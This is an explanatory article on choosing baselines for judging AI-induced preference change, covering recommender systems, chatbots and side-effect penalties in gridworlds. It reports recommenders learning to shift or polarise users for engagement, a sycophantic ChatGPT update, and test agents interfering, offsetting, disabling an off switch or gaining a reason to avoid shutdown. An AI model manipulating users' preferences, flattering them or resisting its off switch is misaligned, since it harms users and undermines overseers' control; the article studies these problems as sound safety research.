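# Choosing the no-influence baseline for judging AI-induced preference change

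## Why a rule against manipulation needs a baseline

AI-induced preference change is a change that an AI system causes in what a person wants, likes or values. The system might be a chatbot or a recommender system, which is software that picks and orders the items in a news or video feed. To say that such a system changed someone, we must compare the person's preferences with a baseline, which is what the person would have wanted otherwise, either at one time or over a period. There are several possible baselines, and the same feed can look harmless against one and intrusive against another.

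### Preferences change anyway

The choice of baseline matters because preferences change over time, so what people wanted at the start may differ from what they would later have wanted without the AI's influence. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people in the Netherlands for twelve years. Security and self-direction became more important to them, power and stimulation became less important, and the importance of conformity did not change. Most of the change occurred in Millennials, so a single allowance for "normal drift" would fit few people well. The study did not cut participants off from search engines or feeds, so it shows that values drift but not how much of that drift would remain without AI.

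People also misjudge how their own preferences have changed. Over the 13 years covered by *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less. Asking people afterwards what they used to want is therefore a poor way to recover a baseline. People may be no better at predicting how they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and at every age people reported a lot of change in the past decade but expected little in the next. This may partly explain why present preferences feel like the obvious baseline, though Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves and had no data on actual change.

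Some preference changes are much quicker. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger alters how impatient people are, that people often value an option more after choosing it, and that the wording of a question affects which preference people express. Even carefully measuring someone's starting preferences can change them slightly.

### How an AI can gain by changing people

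A policy is a rule that determines what an AI does in each situation. For a feed, it determines which items to show a person with a given history. A reward is the number that training is meant to increase. In recommender systems, it is usually some visible sign of engagement, such as clicks or likes (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*). Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward accumulated over time.

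The problem arises because the system is rewarded for clicks over time. Tomorrow's clicks depend on what the reader likes tomorrow, which depends partly on what the feed shows today. Some tastes also bring the system more reward than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons: there may be more content to satisfy one taste than another, and a strong taste may produce more engagement than a weak one. A reward based only on clicks doesn't penalize the change in preferences itself, so a system could completely overwrite a reader's preferences and still score well if the reader kept clicking.

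*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a numerical example of this with an imaginary user called Bob. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the system receives a reward of −100 the first time it pushes them. The push turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist who likes them, so every later push brings +100. After two steps the total is zero. From the third step on, converting Bob yields the most reward, even though he would have hated the idea at the start. A reward that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step is enough to produce this policy, without malice or any concept of persuasion in the system.

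Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same pattern in a simulation, where a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with early political recommendations so that later ones along the same lines would succeed more often. This is evidence about the incentive but not about any real feed. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. The objective itself is in current use, however. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes finding early behaviour that precedes a lasting move from low to higher engagement, so that a recommender can learn from that behaviour as a proxy for long-term engagement.

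Chatbots raise a similar problem when developers reward them for pleasing people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that the company released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The model validated doubts and fuelled anger, yet the users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a different chatbot, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and that the engineers decided against training on that signal directly.

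Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, isolated one cause. They trained a language model on the reactions of simulated users and varied the share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. For every ten percentage points added to that share, the model became three to four points more likely to side with people whom an online community had judged to be at fault. It treated people who asked to be told if they were wrong nearly the same as people who made no request. These findings concern the AI's behavior, and neither OpenAI nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether users came to want different things, which would have required a baseline.

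### Relative to what?

The natural remedy, a rule against influencing the user, is impossible to follow literally, because a feed has to show something, in some order, and whatever it shows will have some effect. Kanwal and Tran call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable". The rule also can't require the user's preferences to stay the same while the AI is running, since they would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues write in the 2024 paper that anyone who says an AI influenced a person has to answer the question "relative to what?"

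A rule about the effects of manipulation needs a baseline to compare them with. Manipulation can also be defined by its means. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding, and they note that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. On this view, a lie is manipulative even if it influences nobody, so a ban on lying seems to need no baseline. But such a ban does little about recommender systems, where every article in the feed may be true and the complaint is about how a year of reading them changes the reader. Tests of chatbots can cover both means and effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures harmful behaviour by the model separately from changes in participants, which it reports relative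 to people who received no AI.

The comparison yields the induced shift, the difference between a person's preferences under the AI being judged and the same person's preferences under the baseline. The main candidates for the baseline are these:

- Starting preferences. The starting-preference baseline holds fixed whatever the person wanted when the interaction began, so any later change counts as a shift, whatever caused it.
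- Life without the AI. Here the baseline is natural preference evolution, meaning how the person's preferences would have changed without the AI's influence. Formal models often represent the AI's absence by a do-nothing policy, which always takes a "no operation" action.
- A random system. The person still gets a feed, but chance picks the items, so no aim lies behind the selection.
- A default or older system. This might be a chronological feed, or the version that was running before the latest update. The general term is default policy: any reference system whose effect on preferences one is prepared to treat as acceptable. A random feed can also serve as one.

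The right baseline also depends on the setting. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison may be minimal intervention in some contexts and a human tutor for an AI that teaches.

### One reader, two feeds, four baselines

An invented example shows how the choice of baseline can change which of two AI feeds appears to have influenced a reader more. Suppose a reader's interest in long news articles starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. After a year, it would be 50 with no feed, 44 with a random feed and 46 with a chronological feed. AI feed P would leave it at 50, and AI feed Q would leave it at 40. P changed the reader more if the baseline is the reader's starting interest, but Q did if the baseline is a year with no feed.

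| Baseline | Interest under the baseline | Distance of P (50) | Distance of Q (40) | Closer feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting preferences | 40 | 10 | 0 | Q |
| No feed | 50 | 0 | 10 | P |
| Random feed | 44 | 6 | 4 | Q |
| Chronological feed | 46 | 4 | 6 | P |

Two baselines favour P and two favour Q. The disagreement comes only from the choice of baseline, because each feed does exactly the same things to the reader in every row. The starting-preference and no-feed baselines give opposite verdicts, since the feed that had no effect by one measure had the largest effect in the table by the other.

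Only one of these futures happens to each reader. Researchers estimate the others, either with a model of how preferences change or with an experiment that puts similar people under different conditions. In an experiment, the baseline is whatever the control group receives.

A designer can also build the baseline into the training objective, as a penalty for moving people away from it. Suppose P earns 97 points of engagement over the year and Q earns 100, and the designer subtracts one point for each point of distance from the baseline. If the baseline is people's starting preferences, P scores 87 and Q scores 100, so training would favour Q. If it is no feed, P scores 97 and Q scores 90, so training would favour P. With the chronological baseline, P is closer but Q still scores higher, 94 to 93, because the difference in distance is too small to offset Q's higher engagement. Doubling the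 penalty would put P ahead, 89 to 88, so the result depends on the penalty's weight as well as on the baseline.

Unlike a measurement made after the event, a penalty also gives the AI an incentive. An AI penalised for any departure from 40 has a reason to keep the reader there, even though the reader would have reached 50 without the AI. Acting to stop a change that would otherwise have happened is called interference. Some baselines can also reward offsetting, in which the AI undoes an effect it has already had.

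The remaining use of a baseline is to supply the preferences for scoring outcomes. The feed's choices are then judged by the preferences the reader would have had under the baseline, not by how far the reader has moved. Suppose that at the end of the year the feed can show either a long article, worth as much to the reader as the reader's interest in long articles, or a video clip, worth 45. By the reader's starting preferences, the article is worth 40, so the clip is the better choice. By the preferences the reader would have had with no feed, the article is worth 50 and is the better choice. The clip is also better under the random baseline, where the article is worth 44, while the article is better under the chronological baseline, where it is worth 46.

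This split matches the one in the table only because 45 lies halfway between P and Q. If the clip were worth 42, the random baseline would select the article here but still put Q closer in the table. A baseline defended as a measure of influence may therefore need a separate defence as a standard of value. Carroll and colleagues have used baselines in all three ways. In their 2022 paper they measured and penalised shifts, and in their 2024 paper they analysed an objective that scores each of the AI's actions by the preferences the person would have had without it.

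### Distance is not harm

The numbers in the table don't show that either feed did anything wrong. Q leaves the reader ten points less interested in long articles than a year without a feed would have. It may have done so by serving short, fast, exciting items until long ones felt like work, similar to Kanwal and Tran's example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment. Or it may have led the reader to a good podcast. The distance is 10 in both cases, and it would also be 10 if a feed had raised the reader's interest to 60. P's distance of 0 from the no-feed baseline means only that the reader ended up with the same level of interest as without a feed, and P may still have affected how the reader got there.

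In 2022, Carroll and colleagues treated a large departure from a trusted baseline as a reason to investigate, and accepted that the method would sometimes penalise safe policies. Two years later, they pointed out that changing the person may be the main reason to have a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran warn that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient where a person's existing course already involves addiction or violence, because the AI that stays closest to that baseline then helps least.

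## Side-effect penalties: starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

Researchers studying robots had to choose a baseline before researchers studying recommender systems did. They were working on side effects, which are changes that an agent (an AI that takes actions) makes to its surroundings although its task doesn't call for them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking that vase, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot might damage. A general penalty for changing the environment would remove the need for a list, but the designer would then have to define what counts as unchanged.

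### The penalty and its three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into parts that a designer can choose separately. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ in a state $s_t$, which is a full description of its surroundings at that moment. It then receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

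Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline state, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty on feeds P and Q in the previous section had the same form, with a weight of 1 and then 2. The penalty discourages side effects but doesn't forbid them, so the agent can still do irreversible things that its task requires. The reward for making an omelette is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs, whereas the reward for a slightly shorter walk is smaller than the penalty for breaking a vase.

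The baselines differ in when the agent stops acting, which the notation below shows as a number in brackets.

- Starting state: $s'_t = s_0$. The comparison is always with the world as it was when the agent began.
- Inaction: $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$. The comparison is with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- Stepwise inaction: $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$. The comparison is with the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did up to the previous step and then done nothing for one step.

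Doing nothing here has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) had used a more drastic baseline, a world in which nobody ever successfully turned the AI on. The two baselines can give different results because people may behave differently around an idle robot than around no robot.

### Sushi on a belt, then a vase

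Amodei and colleagues had already noted that a robot penalised for every departure from the starting state will resist changes from any source, including other people. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world to show this. A conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt on the way. Eating is irreversible, so once the sushi is gone, the agent can no longer reach the starting state or any other state that contains the sushi. A penalty for losing those states therefore gives it a reason to stop the customer from eating, which is a form of interference. The inaction baseline removes this incentive because the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too.

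In a variant of the sushi example, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalized for the difference at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. Since the agent has already collected its reward, its best move is to put the vase back on the belt and let it break, which is an example of offsetting.

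*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant when they revised their paper. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase. At the next step, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it alone but would get a new one for putting it back.

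Stepwise inaction solves the vase problem by taking the agent's earlier actions as given, but this also makes the penalty miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. By then, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent gets no penalty for the damage.

The usual fix is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would follow if the agent did nothing. One rollout starts from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in only one of them, and the agent is penalized for that difference when it acts. Turner and colleagues compared the two rollouts at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues summed the differences over all later steps, giving distant ones less weight. Both methods need a model that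 predicts the consequences of doing nothing, and the gridworlds came with a perfect one.

### What the agents did

The experiments also varied the deviation measure $d$, and some of the results make no sense without it. The simplest measure, unreachability, asks how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability looks at every possible state $s$ and averages how much harder it has become to reach:

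$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $R(x; s)$ is close to 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $s$ quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all. Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of arbitrary goals and measures how much the agent's ability to achieve each one has changed.

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure. They scored behaviour from 0 (the bad behaviour) to 1 (the desired one). For each penalty they used whichever of eight weights $\beta$ scored best, so a poor choice among those eight can't explain a failure.

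| Baseline | Sushi belt | Vase belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Interference with relative reachability and attainable utility | Desired behaviour |
| Inaction | Desired behaviour | Offsetting in most versions |
| Stepwise inaction | Desired behaviour | Desired behaviour |

On the sushi belt, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while the starting-state agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0, so a penalty meant to make the agent more careful made it do worse. The starting-state agent that used unreachability left the sushi alone, but only because its penalty had no effect on its choices. It couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at the maximum.

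On the vase belt, the choice of deviation measure could likewise prevent offsetting under the inaction baseline. Of the eight versions of the penalty, five produced offsetting, one gave mixed results and two behaved well. The two that behaved well measured only whether the agent could still reach a state, not how long it would take. Lifting a vase off the belt is reversible, so they did not penalize the rescue and the agent had nothing to offset. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this work, states that the choice of baseline causes interference and offsetting, but the deviation measure can mitigate them.

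Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison in five gridworlds, changing one part of their method at a time. With the stepwise baseline, their planning agent passed all five tests. With the starting-state baseline, it failed the interference test by blocking a pallet that was moving towards a person, and with the inaction baseline, it failed the offsetting test. The two sets of experiments differed on one test, which involved an off switch. The starting-state agent disabled the switch in Turner and colleagues' version but left it alone in Krakovna and colleagues' version.

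Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, then gave interference a formal definition. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the side-effect term remains, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total that a policy $\pi$ earns from that term when it starts in $s_0$. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the baseline policy $\pi'$:

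$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

In other words, an agent with no task should have no reason to do anything except follow the baseline. Their own method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode, since a future task might involve sushi. When they counted only the tasks that would still be achievable after doing nothing, the agent never took it. When a neural network approximated the calculation, adding the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

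The scores confirm that the incentives follow from the choice of baseline, and that an agent trained with an ordinary learning algorithm acts on them. The researchers designed these tiny worlds to bring out particular failures, so the scores don't predict how often a real system would interfere or offset.

### Should an agent undo its own effects?

After these results, the stepwise baseline looked like the best of the three. The 2020 paper argues against it with an example. An agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. The penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase will break if it does nothing,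 so the new baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no reason to close the door. The ordinary inaction baseline still compares the outcome with one in which nobody opened the door, so an agent using it closes the door.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but in this case we want the agent to do it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) adds the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light. The car will now run over a pedestrian if it does nothing further, so the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to brake. The agent shouldn't undo its rescue of the vase on the belt, because saving the vase was the point of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop.

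Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to preserve the effects that matter. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, and not only when it rescues the vase, it loses reward by putting the vase back.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, accept the door example but find three faults with this fix. First, a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore the harm the finished task causes. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because reward arrives bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline, and suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of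 reaching the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from the agent's other effects.

For rewards that come rarely, Krakovna also suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns one. After the rescue, the comparison would begin from a world with a rescued vase. This would do little for a news feed, where a click may arrive every few seconds, because the baseline would restart so often that it would be close to the stepwise one. Lindner and colleagues' point about reward arriving bit by bit also applies to feeds, so neither repair is easy to apply to them.

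### When doing nothing is dangerous

Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot that stops moving is usually harmless, but not if it is carrying a heavy box. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because it compares the AI's action at every step with letting go of the wheel. The ordinary inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI took over a car that was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that, as a result, an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway.

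Rollouts have the same problem. If the agent considers a jump, the simulation has it take off and then do nothing to control its landing.

These examples reflect a disagreement about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to describe a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use it to describe what happens by default, only to filter out events that the agent didn't cause, so a baseline can be correct even if the outcome it describes is terrible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes the side-effects literature as using baselines to measure impact and constrain behaviour, and distinguishes them from the reference values that the paper itself uses to judge how well an agent performs.

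Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* that a side-effect penalty alone can lead an agent to leave a bad default in place. They considered all three baselines and chose stepwise inaction. Their agent walks to a goal past large vats, which it can smash, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one. In the simplest of those layouts, an agent with no penalty freed the person in 98.7% of late training episodes, only because the vat stood in its way. With the side-effect penalty, the rate dropped to 0.3%. The person would have stayed trapped if the agent had done nothing, so the agent was penalized for smashing the vat but not for leaving them there. They then added a reward for improving the other person's situation, measured against the same baseline, and the rate rose to 99.8%.

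*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the comparison with doing nothing to software agents rather than gridworlds. It proposes pricing the risks of such agents' actions, much as an insurer would. An action has side effects if it changes the likely next state of something on an agreed list, compared with a null action or one that the contract names as "no-op", and the agent can't easily reverse the change. Like the stepwise baseline, this comparison starts from the present situation and covers one step. The list includes ledgers, databases and legal commitments. The scheme doesn't price text generation, so it seems to leave out a conversation that changes what the user wants.

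### The reader, month by month

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues applied close variants of the starting-state and inaction baselines to recommender systems, treating both a user's initial preferences and natural preference shifts as "safe shifts". The invented reader can again illustrate how all three baselines work. Her interest in long articles starts at 40, and without the AI it would be 45 at month 6 and 50 at month 12. This time the AI has raised it to 55 by month 6. If the AI then left her alone, her interest would still grow to 60 by month 12.

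Each half-year counts as one step. At month 12, the starting-preference baseline is 40, the inaction baseline is 50 and the stepwise baseline is 60. The table gives the penalty at month 12 for three actions the AI could take in the second half of the year.

| What the AI does after month 6 | Interest at month 12 | Penalty, starting preferences (40) | Penalty, inaction (50) | Penalty, stepwise (60) |
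|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes her back to where she began | 40 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Steers her to where she would have been | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaves her alone | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Each baseline gives the lowest penalty to a different choice. The starting-preference baseline favours pushing her interest down to 40, which removes her own growth along with the AI's influence, just as it favours taking the sushi off the belt. The inaction baseline favours offsetting, so the AI would spend six months making her less interested in long articles than she is on course to be. The stepwise baseline gives that same steering a penalty of 10 and leaving her alone a penalty of zero, because it treats the ten points the AI added before month 6 as part of her existing preferences.

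Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the environment comes to suit people. The starting state baseline assumes that things are already as they should be, and the inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at the beginning will bring them there. The stepwise baseline assumes that those processes keep readjusting to whatever the agent does. These assumptions carry over well to the reader's preferences, where we would be trusting, respectively, what she wanted in month 0, how she would have developed by herself, or how she goes on developing after the AI has influenced her. The last is hard to accept if we were worried about that influence to begin with.

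The stepwise baseline does penalize the AI's influence, but it counts each change only once. Suppose the AI adds one point a month for a year, the points last, and her own growth continues as before. The stepwise penalty is 1 each month, 12 in total. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty is 1 in the first month, 2 in the second and 12 in the last, which adds up to 78. At the same weight, a slow and lasting change in someone's tastes therefore incurs a much smaller total penalty under the stepwise baseline, and a designer who switched to it from the inaction baseline without changing $\beta$ would loosen the constraint considerably.

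A plain stepwise penalty can also miss delayed effects. Suppose the AI introduces her to a long-running series in month 5. Her interest at month 6 is still 45, but she is now on course for 58 at month 12. The penalty is zero at month 6, because doing nothing would also have left her at 45, and zero at month 12, because by then doing nothing also leads to 58. A rollout at month 6 would compare 58 with 50 and give a penalty of 8. To calculate it, the designer has to predict how a taste will develop over six months without the AI, which is much harder than predicting the movement of a conveyor belt.

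Chance makes the prediction harder still. Krakovna and colleagues describe a room in which a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the visitor alone when he would knock it over, and to avoid breaking the vase itself otherwise. The agent should therefore be compared with what this visitor was going to do, not with an average over visitors. They don't know how to do this outside a simulation. In the reader's case, the chance event might be a friend lending her a magazine. Suppose her interest would reach 60 with the magazine and 40 without it, and the two are equally likely, so her expected interest is 50. If the friend does lend it, an AI held to that average would try to take away the ten points that came from her friend.

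Whether the AI should undo its influence after month 6 also depends on what she uses it for. If she asked for help getting into long-form journalism, the extra ten points are like the rescued vase, and an AI that removed them would be undoing its own work. If she only wanted the news, the numbers would be the same, but the extra points would be more like the open door.

### A reader is not a vase

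Unlike a vase, a reader may care whether she is put back where she was. If she is glad to be reading more long articles, then steering her from 55 back to 50 is a new attempt to change what she wants, this time against her wishes, and the AI would have to do it by withholding things she now looks for. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but none of the three baselines takes into account whether she likes the change.

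She may also have acted on her new interest, by paying for a subscription or joining a reading group. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) make this general objection to the inaction baseline: reversing a change from long ago can do severe harm, because people have made decisions that rely on it. They are less concerned about short-term offsetting, such as closing the door on the way out. On that reasoning, an AI that has steered someone towards something unpleasant should probably undo the change if it notices within a day, but be much more careful if it notices after two years.

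The deviation measure also works differently for preferences. In the gridworlds, counting only lost options helped to prevent some offsetting, because a rescued vase leaves the agent with at least as many options as a broken one. A change in taste has no such direction. Moving from 50 to 60 is a gain for someone who values long articles and a loss for someone who would rather be outdoors, so a designer who wants to penalise only the bad changes must first say which preferences are better. Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty with physical side effects. In their example, an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalised for the weight of its waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a large amount of oxygen.

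We could ask the reader whether she endorses the change, but the months that changed her taste may also have produced her endorsement. Bob, the imaginary user from the previous section, would also have said at the end that he was happy with his conspiracy theories. Asking her at month 0 whether she would welcome such a change avoids that problem, but it means judging everything that follows by her starting preferences.

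## A recommender compared with random recommendations

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to penalise unwanted changes in taste without saying which tastes are better. They chose a few ways a user's preferences might develop that they were fairly willing to trust, and called these "safe shifts". The further a recommender takes its users' preferences from the safe shifts, the worse it scores.

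The paper uses two baselines. The first is the user's starting preferences, held fixed throughout. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude", since people change anyway. The second is how the user's preferences would change if a recommender picked items at random, which is the paper's version of natural preference evolution.

### The distance measure

In the paper's model, the user's preferences at step $t$ are a vector $u_t$, and each item of content is a vector too. The recommender offers a slate, which is a selection of items, and the user picks one of them, $x_t$. Engagement is the product $x_t^\top u_t$, which is large when the item and the preferences point the same way. The distance between the user's preferences under the recommender's policy $\pi$ and the preferences on a safe course is

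$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Both terms score the same item, the one the user picked from this recommender's slate. The first uses the preferences the user has by then, and the second uses the preferences the user would have had on the safe course. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Carroll and colleagues draw preferences as a scale from dry journalism to sensationalized news. If a feed has turned a reader of dry journalism into a fan of sensational stories, the stories this reader now picks score high on the first term and low on the second, so the distance is large.

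This isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can be zero when the preferences differ, and it can be negative. Suppose preferences and items are directions on a circle, as in the paper's simulation, and engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. A user whose preference would have been at 130° is now at 70°. If she picks an item at 100°, it lies 30° from both preferences, so the distance is zero even though her preference has moved by 60°. If she picks one at 120°, it suits her old preference better than her new one, so the distance is −0.34. The measure penalizes the recommender for items that she likes more because she has changed, and adds no penalty for a change that doesn't affect the value of what she picks.

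The training objective is engagement minus a weighted distance from each baseline. Let $A$ be the total value of the chosen items by the user's actual preferences, $S$ their value by her starting preferences and $N$ their value by her random-feed preferences. Then

$$A - \nu_1 (A - S) - \nu_2 (A - N) = (1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\,A + \nu_1 S + \nu_2 N$$

Carroll and colleagues give $A$, $S$ and $N$ equal weight, which amounts to setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. The penalty on influence therefore also scores outcomes, since each item counts for the average of its value to the user as she is, as she was and as she would have been with a random feed. If the designer raised both weights to one half, the user's actual preferences would affect the objective only through what she picks.

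### From a user who has seen everything to a random feed

The paper uses a random feed to approximate natural preference change. Ideally, natural change would be that of an "omniscient" user, who has direct access to all content, can process it, and fully controls how her own preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the paper substitutes a user who receives random slates. This at least removes the recommender's objective, and with it the recommender's ability to give the user a skewed idea of what content exists. Elsewhere the paper describes the same random feed as an approximation to having no recommender at all.

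A random feed could be a good stand-in for someone with no recommender and a poor one for someone who has taken in everything, or the reverse. Someone with no recommender reads what friends pass on or what a search turns up, and never comes across most of what exists. Her preferences are arguably free of the recommender's influence. Someone who has taken in everything has had far more exposure than any feed could deliver, and might have changed more than any feed would have changed her, but her preferences are arguably well informed.

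A random recommender is a poor stand-in for the omniscient user when slates are small. A viewer who sees ten random videos learns very little about a platform that hosts billions, and may well be misled. This problem doesn't arise in the simulation, where a slate is a set of proportions over 36 kinds of content and the random recommender offers every kind in equal proportion at every step. The simulated users see the whole catalogue and correctly expect the next slate to look the same, so they are much closer to the omniscient user than anyone scrolling through a real random feed.

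A random feed also depends on what is in the catalogue. The simulated catalogue is perfectly even, with as much content at 10° as at 200°, but real catalogues are not. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that samples YouTube at random by searching for randomly generated video addresses. A video with 150 views has more views than about two thirds of the videos on the platform. *How big is YouTube?* reports a median of 39 views and notes that YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least ten thousand. Zheng and colleagues point out that many uploaders don't seem to be trying to reach a broad audience. A year of random YouTube would therefore consist mostly of videos that hardly anyone has watched, many of them meant for a small circle that doesn't include the viewer. It's hard to see why the tastes she formed by watching them should count as natural.

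The baseline would also change with the catalogue. If somebody uploaded a hundred million clips of one kind, the preferences people develop on a random feed might shift towards them, moving the baseline closer to or further from an AI feed that had not changed. Uploaders also respond to what the existing recommender promotes, so a random sample of their work includes some of the recommender's influence in a baseline meant to exclude it.

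Even with an ideal catalogue, random recommendations can influence people. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes three controlled experiments with digital songs. In the first, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people were willing to pay, even after controlling for their preferences. Averaging over many random feeds, as the paper's metric does, would cancel opposing effects but leave any effect that all the feeds share.

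Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, give an example of such a pull. (Hadfield-Menell is an author of both papers.) It comes from mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. They model it by moving the user's preferences a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards each item shown:

$$u_{t+1} - u_t = \gamma\,(v_t - u_t)$$

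where $v_t$ is the item. When the items are random, preferences end up scattered around the centre of the catalogue, wherever they began. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a value from their simulations, the average user keeps only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of her original distance from the centre after ten items. An opera lover would come out with blander tastes. A recommender that simply kept giving her opera would then receive a penalty under the random baseline, because her surviving love of opera counts as a departure from it.

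The result would differ under other psychological effects, such as hedonic adaptation. In that case people return to a personal baseline whatever happens to them, so the random feed and the AI feed would leave them with the same tastes and the penalty would be zero. Curmei and colleagues didn't test which of their models fits real users, so how much a random feed changes people's tastes remains an open question.

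### What the simulated users were like

Carroll and colleagues needed to know their users' true preferences in order to check the method, and no platform can observe those. They therefore simulated the users, with starting preferences spread around 130° on the circle. A user with preferences $u$ picks an item $x$ from slate $s$ with probability

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^\top u}$$

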